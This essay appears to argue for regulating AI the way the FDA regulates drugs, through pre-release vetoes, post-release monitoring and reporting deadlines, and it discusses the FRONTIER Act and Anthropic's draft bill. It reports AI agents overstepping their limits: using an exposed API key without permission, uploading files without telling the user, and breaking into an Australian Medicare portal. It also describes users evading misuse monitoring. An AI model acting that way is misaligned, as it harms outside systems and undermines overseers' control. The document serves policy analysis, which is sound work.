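| Enforceable ban | The FDA can punish sellers, and insurers mostly won't pay for unapproved drugs. | A government can stop a company under its control from running a model, but cannot recall published weights. | Easier for models on a developer's own computers, and no easier for open-weight ones. |

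Carpenter and Ezell think the greatest obstacles are enforcement and, above all, the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. Some risks have known outcomes and unknown odds, but AI may also have outcomes that people fail to imagine. Financial regulators had a similar problem before 2008, when their stress tests did not include a bad enough fall in house prices. Carpenter and Ezell also warn against imposing the strictest rule whenever someone can imagine a disaster.

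This condition remains the hardest to meet. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ran from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it counted cheating. A regulator could not easily defend either a refusal or an approval based on such a result. But the better uplift trials show that testers can measure narrow effects, such as how much a model helps novices in a laboratory. A veto based on a few well-tested abilities is therefore more realistic than a general verdict on whether a model is safe.

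Enforcement looks more promising than it did in 2024, at least for models that a developer runs itself. Carpenter and Ezell suggested that computing providers could notice large training runs, and that the cost of those runs might leave only a few firms to watch. They also noted that cheaper methods could bring in many smaller developers. An approval system therefore works best in an industry with few competitors. That lack of competition is a drawback, and the system's paperwork could help preserve it.

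Carpenter and Ezell also noted a difference between drugs and AI models that matters more now. Hardly anyone is likely to steal and use a failed drug, but an unreleased model can still be stolen or used by staff, and it can do harm during a test, as the Hugging Face attack showed. *Certified Safe* therefore proposes that the regulator authorise a large training run before it starts, agree the requirements and tests during training, and check the results before release. Even so, the proposal lists unauthorised internal use as one way a developer could evade the system.

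### The cost of saying no

Economists have long argued that the FDA's caution kills people. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) found that the number of new drugs introduced each year fell by more than half after the 1962 law, and concluded that patients lost more from having fewer new drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones. The law was probably not the only cause of the fall, because drug discovery also slowed elsewhere. Better evidence comes from the 1990s, when industry fees paid for faster reviews. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that the extra speed saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs approved in that period and later withdrawn caused the loss of at most 56,000.

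A regulator also has a reason to be too slow. If the FDA approves a drug it should have refused, journalists can find the victims, but the people who died waiting for a good drug are hard to identify. An AI regulator would have the same incentive to delay, even though a delayed model might have helped doctors, researchers or people defending computer networks.

Most users would lose less from a delayed model than patients lose from a delayed drug, because users can keep using the previous model while a patient with an untreatable disease has nothing else to take. But a review would delay every release, so users would always be behind by the length of the review. A 30-day review would take less than half of the 69 days between Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2. The FDA's usual target for a standard review of a new molecule is ten months after it accepts the application, and four more versions could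 come out in that time. A review of AI models would have to run alongside training, finish within weeks and cover only models that might have crossed a severe threshold.

A more serious objection is that the standard for refusing a model could be vague. The FDA refuses a drug when the sponsor has not shown that it is safe and effective for a stated use, and decades of guidance and precedent explain what that means. Without an agreed test for when a model is too dangerous, an official could refuse one because the president disliked the company. The remedy is to write the threshold and the test in advance, give reasons for every refusal and let the developer appeal. This is another reason to limit the veto to abilities that testers can measure.

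Foreign and open-weight models are the hardest problem. If the United States refused an American model, users could switch to a Chinese one, and companies such as DeepSeek publish weights that anyone can download. Carpenter and Ezell offer a mildly hopeful precedent in European countries, which used to regulate drugs less strictly than the United States but moved towards the American approach instead of competing to be lenient. Drug companies, however, had to sell through pharmacies and hospitals in each country. People can download a model without going through a local seller, so a veto fails for weights that are already public.

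### One drug, one use

When the FDA approves a drug, it weighs benefit against harm for a particular use. Hair loss may be an acceptable side effect of a cancer drug, but it would not be for a headache pill. The FDA kept thalidomide off the market as a sedative, then in 1998 approved it for a painful complication of leprosy, with strict controls to keep it away from pregnant women.

In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would have outside verifiers judge whether a developer has reduced risk far enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, 2026). This test resembles the FDA's approach, but an AI model has many uses, and applying the test to all of them at once produces odd results.

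Suppose a catastrophe would cost $500 billion and a popular model brings $20 billion of benefits a year. The benefits outweigh the risk as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 4% a year. For a model with benefits of $200 million a year, the limit would be 0.04%. The rule would therefore allow more danger from weapons when more people use a model to write emails. A fairer calculation would count only the benefits a new model adds to those of existing models. If the popular model adds $1 billion a year, its limit falls to 0.2%.

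The thalidomide verdicts suggest that it is better to judge the dangerous use separately. Anthropic already does something like this by offering one model as both Fable and Mythos. A regulator could refuse general access to a dangerous ability and still allow the rest of the model, provided the developer could show that the safeguards hold. With this change, weighing benefits against risks can carry over from drugs to AI. The approach doesn't work for models with published weights, because anyone who has the weights can try to train the safeguards away.

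### What governments can stop today

Developers don't need approval from any American agency before releasing a frontier model. The voluntary 30-day review that the White House set up in 2026 lets officials see the evidence but gives them no power to act on it. As long as the testing framework is unpublished, outsiders also can't tell what officials are looking for, whereas a drug sponsor can read the FDA's guidance before designing a trial.

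In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and can't be enforced in court, though Trump called it morally binding. If an auditor found a problem, the company would decide what to do about it.

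In June 2026, the government nevertheless forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports. Claude Fable 5, one of those models, later returned. Congress had passed no federal AI law, so officials evidently don't need one to halt an American company's service.

An FDA refusal comes before a drug goes on sale, after the sponsor has submitted its evidence under a known standard. The June suspension came after release, and no AI statute specified what evidence would justify or end it. It also lasted three weeks, almost a third of the time between two recent Anthropic releases. The episode shows that the government can enforce a ban on a hosted model, but it gives much less evidence about whether officials would use that power fairly.

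The European Union has the strongest standing powers. Since 2 August 2026, under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from a developer, test a general-purpose model itself and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers must notify the Commission about models that may pose systemic risk, but they don't need its permission to release them. These powers resemble the FDA's authority over drugs already on sale. The EU's safeguards are still firmer than any promise to the White House, because a developer that wants European customers has a reason to answer the Commission's questions.

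American states have not gone as far. California's SB 53 makes the largest developers publish a safety framework, follow it and report on their new models, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. The developer still writes the framework and decides whether to release the model, so a company with a vague framework can hardly break it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois' SB 315 are closely related to SB 53. Bills in Congress may soon override parts of all three.

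### Two bills and who has to prove the danger

The FRONTIER Act would cover developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its heaviest duties would fall on companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI. Each of these companies would have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier could see unredacted records and speak to staff. The bill's text, the Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require the verifier to report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months, and to describe any limits on its access. These rules would fix several weaknesses in the agreements that METR and Apollo have had to negotiate.

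The bill would bar large developers from developing or deploying a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement would list the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the fine for not having one would be $10,000 a day. The government could not refuse a statement because of a bad test result.

The power to stop a model comes later. If the Commerce Secretary finds that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary could suspend its development, release or internal use. A catastrophe means at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the Secretary could renew the final order only after a new finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, then go to court. Defying an order could cost $10 million a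 day.

A verifier might conclude that a model's risk outweighs its benefits without finding the danger imminent. It could then report the problem and recommend changes, but the Secretary would have no emergency power to act. The checks would also start slowly. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027 and the department wrote its licensing rules within the 180 days allowed, the largest developers would probably have until the autumn of 2028 to hire a verifier.

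Anthropic's own draft bill would make a model harder to stop. Politico published the draft in October, while the company was showing it to lawmakers. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft sets similar thresholds for harm, but the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court for an order. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the judge would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of not stopping the model.

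The three approaches differ most in what happens when nobody is sure:

| | New drug | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | The sponsor applies for approval. | The Commerce Secretary issues an order. | The Commerce Department asks a court for an order. |
| Who has to prove the case | The sponsor | The Secretary | The department |
| If the evidence is unclear | The drug stays off the market. | The model stays in use. | The model stays in use. |

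Both bills would therefore leave the old incentive in place, because a developer whose tests are too weak to find anything gives the government little evidence to prove a danger. The FRONTIER Act partly makes up for this by giving verifiers their own access. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. According to CNA, he also called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier developers had done. Hashim is more critical of the draft but prefers its provisions on security and on models that escape control to those in the FRONTIER Act.

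Anthropic may have had the events of June in mind when it wrote its draft, which would bar every other federal agency and official from suspending a model. Hashim sees this as a company trying to protect itself from a capricious government. That fear is reasonable, but requiring written reasons, a time limit and an appeal would also address it. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the clause on state laws.

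Neither proposal was law at the start of December 2026. The FRONTIER Act was introduced on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still showed it in committee in September. It had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Any bill not passed before the new Congress opens on 3 January must be reintroduced. House Republicans hoped to meet that deadline with an AI bill from the summer, Obernolte said in Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). The bill would give CAISI $100 million a year, ten times its present budget.

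Democrats will control both chambers in January. On 19 November, Trahan published a revised outline that would let states keep stricter laws than the federal one, but she had not yet released the new bill text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The original would stop states from adding their own duties on transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes. They count at least 259 Democrats in the new House. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes there if every member is present, so a strong bill would need either Trump's signature or the votes of a good number of Republicans.

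Other proposals would also miss parts of the problem. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down a system after a serious incident. The bill covers systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast asks whether it would cover a case like the Hugging Face attack, which began in an internal test of an unreleased model, and its wording suggests it probably would not. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, would go much further, pausing advanced AI development until Congress creates a federal safety agency.

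### When a developer refuses itself

A developer can also decide against a release without any regulator. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI did this with rivals close behind, which is evidence against the view that developers release whatever they can sell.

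The decision shows where one company set its limit on one occasion. Suppose a developer expects to earn $1 billion from a release and would itself lose $20 billion in a catastrophe. On money alone, it should withhold the model if the chance of catastrophe is above 5%. Society might gain $3 billion from the release and lose $500 billion in a catastrophe, so a regulator should refuse the release if the chance is above 0.6%. A sensible developer would withhold the most dangerous models without a regulator but still release those with a risk between 0.6% and 5%.

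Drug companies abandon most of the compounds they test in people, partly because the drugs don't work and partly because they expect the FDA to refuse them. OpenAI acted less than three months after the attack on Hugging Face, while journalists and lawmakers were watching, and might have been less cautious otherwise. Outsiders also can't compare the models that developers held back with those they released despite similar results. Shelving a public release doesn't by itself stop staff from using the model.

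### Whether a smaller threat would do

Some of the other safeguards could work without a full veto. The FRONTIER Act's fine for obstructing a verifier is up to $1 million a day for each violation, so a developer that withheld its transcripts for six months might pay about $180 million. That is enough to deter withholding if releasing the transcripts would require $100 million in extra safeguards, but not if it would require $1 billion. A fine of $1 million a day is about 7% of daily revenue for a company with $5 billion in annual revenue, and less than 1% for a company with $50 billion. A fine that rises with revenue, like the EU's, would be harder to treat as a business expense.

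Mandatory audits with serious fines would probably be enough to obtain the list of tests, the transcripts, the computing logs and private interviews, because the checker can see fairly easily whether the developer has complied. Fines work less well for elicitation, since a developer can spend the required 400 hours without trying very hard.

A gate that checks only whether the file is complete would help with this. The FDA can refuse to accept an application that lacks required parts before it judges the drug. An AI regulator could hold up a release until it had every test result, the log of the search and proof that the testers had found the planted capabilities. It would not have to judge how dangerous the model is, so officials would have less room to favour particular developers. The FRONTIER Act's disclosure statement could become such a gate if it had to include evidence as well as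 addresses. *Certified Safe* also recommends considering some form of approval in any AI regime, because approval encourages companies to be open and to comply.

A complete file may still show that a model is dangerous, or leave the question open. In either case, a court order could be enough for a hosted model whose likely harms are limited, since the developer can switch it off. A court order would be nearly useless once the weights are public, and it would probably come too late for a model that could help someone build a new biological weapon.

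Drug regulators' power to refuse approval therefore transfers to AI, but only with large changes. It should apply before a developer publishes the weights of a frontier model, and before a developer releases or widely uses a model that may have reached a severe threshold. In both cases, the developer should have to prove that its tests could have found the danger. The regulator should decide by a short deadline using published criteria, and courts should be able to review its decisions. If the regulator misses the deadline, the developer could release a hosted model but should wait for a decision before publishing weights.

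## Keep watching after release

When the FDA approves a drug, it relies on evidence from a few thousand patients, and some harms are too rare to appear among so few people. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000. If 3,000 trial patients take it, the chance that none of them has liver failure is

(1 − 1/10,000)^3,000 = 0.74

If a drug causes liver failure in 1 in 10,000 patients, the sponsor would need to test it on about 30,000 people for a 95% chance of seeing even one case (the rule of three). If a million people took the drug after approval, about 100 would have liver failure. Trials also leave out many of the people who later take a drug, such as pregnant women and patients with several illnesses, and often end after a few months even if patients will take the drug for years.

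AI developers have the same problem on a larger scale. Testers may make thousands of attempts to draw out a dangerous ability, but the public makes millions of requests a day, and some users will be more patient and try stranger things than the testers did.

### What the FDA does once a drug is on sale

Many warnings begin with a spontaneous report, in which a doctor, pharmacist or patient who suspects that a drug caused harm tells the company or the FDA. American doctors don't have to report, but companies must forward the reports they receive to the FDA. The FDA stores about two million reports a year in its Adverse Event Reporting System database.

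The company has 15 calendar days to tell the FDA after first learning of a harm that is both serious and unexpected. Serious harms include death, a stay in hospital, lasting disability and birth defects. A harm is unexpected if the drug's current label does not list it. The company must report the harm even if it doesn't believe the drug was responsible. It then investigates, and has another 15 days to report anything new it learns. Most other reports go in a regular summary, which is due every three months at first and later once a year.

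The database shows how many people reported a harm but not how many took the drug, so analysts compare proportions of reports. If 20 of every 1,000 reports about a new drug mention liver failure, compared with 2 of every 1,000 about other drugs, the tenfold difference is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't measure a patient's risk.

Publicity can also distort the number of reported side effects. After the FDA approved the blood thinner Pradaxa in 2010, it received many reports of bleeding. The agency then searched health records and found that new users of Pradaxa bled no more often than new users of warfarin, the older drug. Doctors had probably reported bleeding more readily because Pradaxa was new.

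That search used a pilot version of Sentinel, the FDA's system for checking the records of well over 100 million people. Insurers and hospitals keep the records on their own computers, run programs the FDA sends them, and send back totals. Because the records show who took each drug, the agency can calculate rates of harm. Sentinel works less well for harms that doctors seldom record in a standard way and for drugs that people buy without a prescription.

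The FDA can also order a company to run more studies or restrict who gets a drug. Isotretinoin, an acne drug, causes severe birth defects, so American pharmacies may give it only to registered patients, and those who could become pregnant need regular pregnancy tests. Some patients still become pregnant. As a last resort, the FDA can withdraw its approval, though it usually asks the company to remove the drug and the company agrees.

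### How slowly the tools can work

Most side effects never reach the database. A 2006 review by Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir covered 37 studies that compared the number of side effects reported with the number that occurred. In the median study, 94% went unreported. At that rate, the 100 cases of liver failure above would produce six reports. Six may be enough to reveal a problem, because liver failure is rare in otherwise healthy people and doctors look for a cause. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that the FDA may miss risks that are hard to detect, even though companies have to report adverse events.

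Required studies often run late. The FDA attached 85 study commitments to the new drugs it approved in 2008, and five years later sponsors had fulfilled 26 of them, according to Thomas Moore and Curt Furberg. A later analysis in the *New England Journal of Medicine* of 614 studies for drugs approved in 2009 and 2010 found that, after five to six years, sponsors had finished just over half and had not started about a fifth. The FDA can fine sponsors for delays but has seldom, if ever, done so.

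The arthritis drug Vioxx is the best-known failure. The FDA approved it in May 1999. In March 2000 its maker, Merck, received the results of a trial with about 8,000 patients, in which 0.4% of those on Vioxx and 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller, had heart attacks. The trial had no placebo group, so Vioxx might have been causing heart attacks or, as Merck argued, naproxen might have been preventing them. The FDA consulted outside experts in February 2001, but the label did not describe the result until April 2002.

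The answer came from a trial that Merck ran for another purpose, to test whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon. The trial compared the drug with a placebo in about 2,600 people, and those on Vioxx had roughly twice the rate of heart attacks, strokes and similar events as those on the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, four and a half years after the first trial's results. David Graham, an FDA safety officer, and his colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

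Spontaneous reports helped little because heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, and doctors had no particular reason to blame a painkiller for one. In 2007, partly because of Vioxx, Congress gave the FDA the power to order label changes and studies, and told it to build the record-searching system that became Sentinel.

### What AI developers can see

Victims of AI misuse are also poor sources of reports, because someone who loses money to a scam email can't tell whether a model wrote it. Most of the evidence has to come from the developer's own misuse monitoring.

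A developer that runs a model on its own computers can scan users' requests and the model's replies, typically with small AI models called classifiers. Some classifiers block an answer before the user sees it. Others search stored conversations for patterns, such as dozens of accounts sending nearly the same request. Staff then investigate the accounts that the classifiers flag.

OpenAI published several results of this work in 2026. In August it banned accounts belonging to a scam network in Poipet, Cambodia, and blocked new registrations. The network had used ChatGPT for fake romances, investments and police calls (TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*). Later that month, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described how an investigation of AI-generated social media posts led to a fake think tank that claimed to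 be based in Israel. The campaign seems to have reached few people.

A third report, in October, covered a Russian and an Iranian operation. The Russian operation ran a front organisation in Latin America whose local employees apparently didn't know whom they worked for. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed* reports that OpenAI rated the operation's impact at the second-highest level of a scale for influence operations, the highest rating OpenAI had given since it began these reports.

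Outsiders can check parts of these reports. The Iranian operation placed nearly 100 articles in real media outlets under seven invented names, and anyone can read them. But OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts it banned, and it could not confirm everything that the Russian operators told their superiors. CNA adds that these operators had asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for. Outsiders also can't tell how many similar operations OpenAI missed, so a threat report, like the FDA's database, lists cases without giving a rate.

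A developer could estimate how many scam accounts it missed by comparing two ways of finding them, as ecologists do when they count fish in a lake. Suppose its classifiers find 60 scam accounts, and tips from banks and the police point to 40, with 24 accounts on both lists. The classifiers found 24 of the 40 accounts in the tips, or 60%, so their 60 accounts are probably about 60% of a total of 100. The two lists together contain 76 accounts, so about 24 remain undetected. The estimate is too low if people who hide well from classifiers also hide well from the police, which seems likely.

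A checker could also use positive controls. With the developer's agreement, it could open accounts that imitate misuse and measure how many the developer catches and how quickly. Outsiders would learn more from the published results of such a test than from another case study.

### Where monitoring beats drug surveillance and where it fails

An AI provider can see a dangerous request directly, whereas the FDA has to wait for a doctor to suspect a drug and report it. The provider can then ban the account within minutes, tighten a filter the same day or switch the model off. Merck had no comparable way to stop patients from taking the Vioxx they already had at home. Restricted distribution also carries over to hosted models unchanged, and Anthropic already uses a version of it by limiting Mythos to organisations that pass a check.

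A provider can monitor only what it sees, and some users hide. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, so the operators of a Russian influence operation used virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location. They mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them making campaign content, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). They may have made that content by hand or with another company's model. OpenAI learned about much of the operation because the operators described it to ChatGPT, which a more careful group would not have done.

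A user can also split a dangerous project into harmless-looking pieces and send each to a different service, so that no single provider sees the whole project. Providers could share lists of suspicious accounts, but they would have to include personal details such as phone numbers to recognise the same person across services.

Privacy limits monitoring within one company too. Providers usually delete conversations after a set period and promise some business customers not to store any. Many people also reach a model through another company's product, so the model's provider may see the requests but not who sent them. The AI Now Institute similarly argues that AI systems built from many companies' components are hard to police after release because the origin of each part is hard to trace.

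Sentinel's method could give a checker useful figures while protecting privacy. The checker would write a query, such as how many accounts asked for help with a particular step in weapons work last month and how many got a usable answer. Each provider would run it on its own records and return only totals. For the method to work for AI, an embedded evaluator would need to watch the query run, because the providers control those records.

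No form of monitoring works on downloaded weights, because the developer can't see how people use them. Tablets that a drug recall misses eventually run out or expire, but copies of a model's weights don't.

### Whether watching can prevent a catastrophe

Postmarket surveillance relies on harm that has already happened. If a drug injures 100 people in a million, the first few dozen cases can lead to a warning that protects the rest. This fails the first patients, but it works when each harm is limited and similar harms will follow. If an AI model helps someone start an epidemic, that first case may cause all the harm a warning could have prevented.

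The statistical methods used to monitor drugs also fail for AI catastrophes. Carpenter and Ezell point out that harms in drug testing are more likely to occur often enough for ordinary statistical methods to apply, whereas a catastrophe may never have happened before. By the rule of three, a year without a catastrophe is still consistent with a rate of up to three a year. After three such years the limit is one a year, which no government would accept. METR relied partly on the absence of harm when it assessed Opus 4.6 several months after its release. That was reasonable evidence that the model was not automating dangerous research on a large scale, but it would be weak evidence about the risk of a disaster expected once in 20 years.

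A disaster usually takes several steps, so a monitor can count the people who complete only some of them. Aviation does this by tracking near misses. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of them from American pilots and air traffic controllers, who get some protection from penalties if they report promptly. Airlines can use these reports to find runways that are easy to confuse before a crash happens.

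Suppose a provider finds 200 users in a year who seriously try to get help with a biological weapon. Twenty get past the safeguards at least once, and two obtain a complete and accurate method. If 5% of people with such a method could carry it out, roughly the share of novices who finished the core tasks in Hong's laboratory trial, the expected number of successes is 2 × 0.05, or 0.1 a year. If the provider detects only a fifth of the attempts, the expected number is 0.5.

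The 5% is little more than a guess, since determined attackers differ from typical volunteers. The people who escape detection are also likely to be the most capable. So the calculation can't show that a model is safe, but it is more useful for spotting change. If the number of users who get past the safeguards rose from 20 to 60 after a new release, the provider would have good reason to act before anyone succeeded.

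On 25 May 2026, OpenAI discovered that one of its models had used an exposed API key (a password for software) without permission, and that another had uploaded a file to the internet without telling the user, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. By the next day, models under test had reached the open internet. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June, and others attacked Hugging Face in July. The May events look like warnings in hindsight, but OpenAI says its reports of individual incidents do not show how often such behaviour occurs (ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*), so outsiders can't tell whether those events were unusual or whether hundreds like them were followed by nothing serious.

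Surveillance after release cannot replace testing before release when the feared harm is a catastrophe. For frequent, limited harms, such as scams and small break-ins, the surveillance used for drugs can be adapted to AI. Counts of attempts and near misses can also support the tests for worse dangers.

### Deadlines for reporting an incident

Other companies and governments can learn from a near miss only if the developer reports it. Carpenter and Ezell note that in 2023 the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advised the US government, called for an adverse event system for AI, with the FDA's as a reference point. Since then lawmakers have written several reporting duties with deadlines. The EU code below is the same voluntary code that covers updates to safety reports.

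| Rule | What developers or companies must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| FDA rule for drugs | Harm that is serious and not on the label | 15 calendar days after the company learns of it |
| California's SB 53 | Mainly deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, and some cases where a model deceives its developer | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar incidents | 72 hours |
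| EU code of practice | Serious incidents linked to a model | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| OpenAI's own framework | Cases that its staff choose for disclosure | 6 or 12 business days, with no fixed limit for complex cases |

The EU code has the best design because it gives developers less time to report an incident when the harm could spread faster. The deadlines apply to a first report, so a developer can file it before finishing its investigation. Signatories also agree to send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident.

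OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September 2026, along with six reports. Any employee can flag an incident, and senior safety staff decide whether to investigate. The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, but sets no timetable for complex ones (Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*). Cases that affect someone outside the company also have no timetable.

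The FDA does the reverse, setting a firm deadline for reporting the most serious harms and allowing more time for the rest. OpenAI has a plausible security reason for waiting, because publicly describing an unrepaired weakness helps attackers. But that is a reason to delay publication, not to delay telling the victim. A rule could require developers to notify the victim and the regulator privately within days, and to report publicly once the victim has fixed the problem.

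The six reports also show that OpenAI took 114 days to publish the cases it had discovered on 25 May. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI had also disclosed such incidents months afterwards, and that OpenAI was working on a way to report its own to the US government.

### Eighty-four days in Australia

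In June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from an Australian health agency, the agent turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website where researchers look up figures from Australia's public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the server without a password, read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file.

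Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of government emails and messages. The break-in happened on 18 June US time, which was 19 June in Australia.

| Date | Event | Days since 18 June |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent breaks into the portal. | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally. | 55 |
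| 27 August | A 15-day deadline would have expired. | 70 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline. | 89 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident. | 93 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it. | 98 |

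A 15-day rule would have brought the email forward by two weeks at most, and a 72-hour rule by 26 days. Neither would have shortened the 55 days before OpenAI's record, which came from a review of billions of old test and training runs that the company began after the Hugging Face attack. A deadline that starts at discovery can even benefit a company that is slow to look for problems.

The FDA deals with this by requiring drug companies to have written procedures for finding and assessing reports of harm, which its inspectors can check. The 15-day rule transfers to AI, but it would need an equivalent duty to search. If OpenAI had scanned the runs of its internet-connected agents every week and then taken the full 15 days, the email would have gone out by 10 July, two months earlier.

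The remaining delay had more to do with where OpenAI sent its notice than when. It emailed an inbox that was meant for security tips from the public and checked once a day. Staff read the email almost 36 hours after it arrived and then spent several days confirming the problem. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, admitted that the agency could manage the inbox better, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*. Drug companies report to the FDA through a dedicated electronic system, and AI developers would need an equivalent channel in each country.

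OpenAI says it waited so it could give agencies a detailed account, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June*, 2026). The drug rule exists partly to prevent this kind of delay. The case was also missing from the six reports OpenAI published on 16 September, which fits its practice of putting cases with outside victims on the slow track.

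The government also had reasons to keep the breach quiet. Two days after that publication, the agency's head of cybersecurity wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to disclose the breach without mutual agreement. Victims often want time to repair a system, but embarrassment can also lead them to delay a useful warning. The regulator that receives these reports should therefore be separate from the agencies that might appear in them.

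Officials judged the impact to be low. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and said the information it accessed included combined health statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. A rule modelled on the FDA's might miss this incident, which was certainly unexpected but arguably not serious. SB 53 would probably not have covered it, since nobody was hurt. The EU's five-day limit applies to serious breaches, and the code mainly concerns models on the European market, while this agent was internal. The event deserved a prompt report because it showed that the agent could and would break into an outside system, and the next target might have held more sensitive data. An AI rule should therefore cover any unauthorised access by a model to an outside system, whatever the damage.

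On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident. One was to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government did not release the review's findings. It also plans a new AI safety regulator. Companies that report on time should get some protection from penalties, much as American pilots do, but the government has not yet decided how many days they will have to report (Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*).

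### Reopening the original claim

A drug's label describes the evidence on its uses and risks, and it can be revised as new evidence appears. Under the 2007 law, when the FDA learns of a serious new risk, it can notify the company, which has 30 days to propose new wording or explain why no change is needed. If the agency disagrees, it can order the change. Before 2007 it had to negotiate with the company, which helps explain why the Vioxx label change took two years.

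A system card could work in the same way. When a credible finding appears after release, the developer would have 30 days to correct the card or defend it, and would mark the disputed claim in the meantime. What it has to redo depends on why the finding was a surprise:

| What investigators conclude | Claim in doubt | What the developer should redo |
|---|---|---|
| The tested version had the ability, and the tests missed it. | That the test can detect the ability | Fix the test, then rerun it on every model it cleared |
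| A later update, tool or scaffold supplied the ability. | That the old result still applied | Run the full tests on the current version |
| The developer had reported the ability, but a safeguard failed. | That the safeguards hold | Test the safeguards |
| The model used a known ability without being asked. | That the model stays within its task | Search other runs for similar behaviour and restrict the model's access |

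The Medicare case probably belongs in the last row. OpenAI had treated a model as High for hacking since February, so an agent's ability to break into an ageing government website was hardly new. The incident casts more doubt on any assurance that OpenAI's internal agents stop when a system denies them access.

The developer shouldn't wait for the new tests before acting. Suppose the original test left a 5% chance that the model was capable. A user then reports a kind of success that would appear 50% of the time if the model were capable and 2% of the time if it weren't. The report raises the chance that the model is capable to 57%. The developer can tighten the safeguards on a hosted model that day and loosen them again if the report turns out to be wrong. A drug company can't withdraw a medicine as easily, because patients may depend on it and doctors may not start prescribing it again.

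A confirmed finding also gives testers a positive control, meaning a model known to have the ability the test should detect. A model that passed its tests and then showed the ability in use is a better control than one with a planted weakness, because the test has already missed the ability once. The developer should keep the exact checkpoint and require every later version of the test to detect the ability in it.

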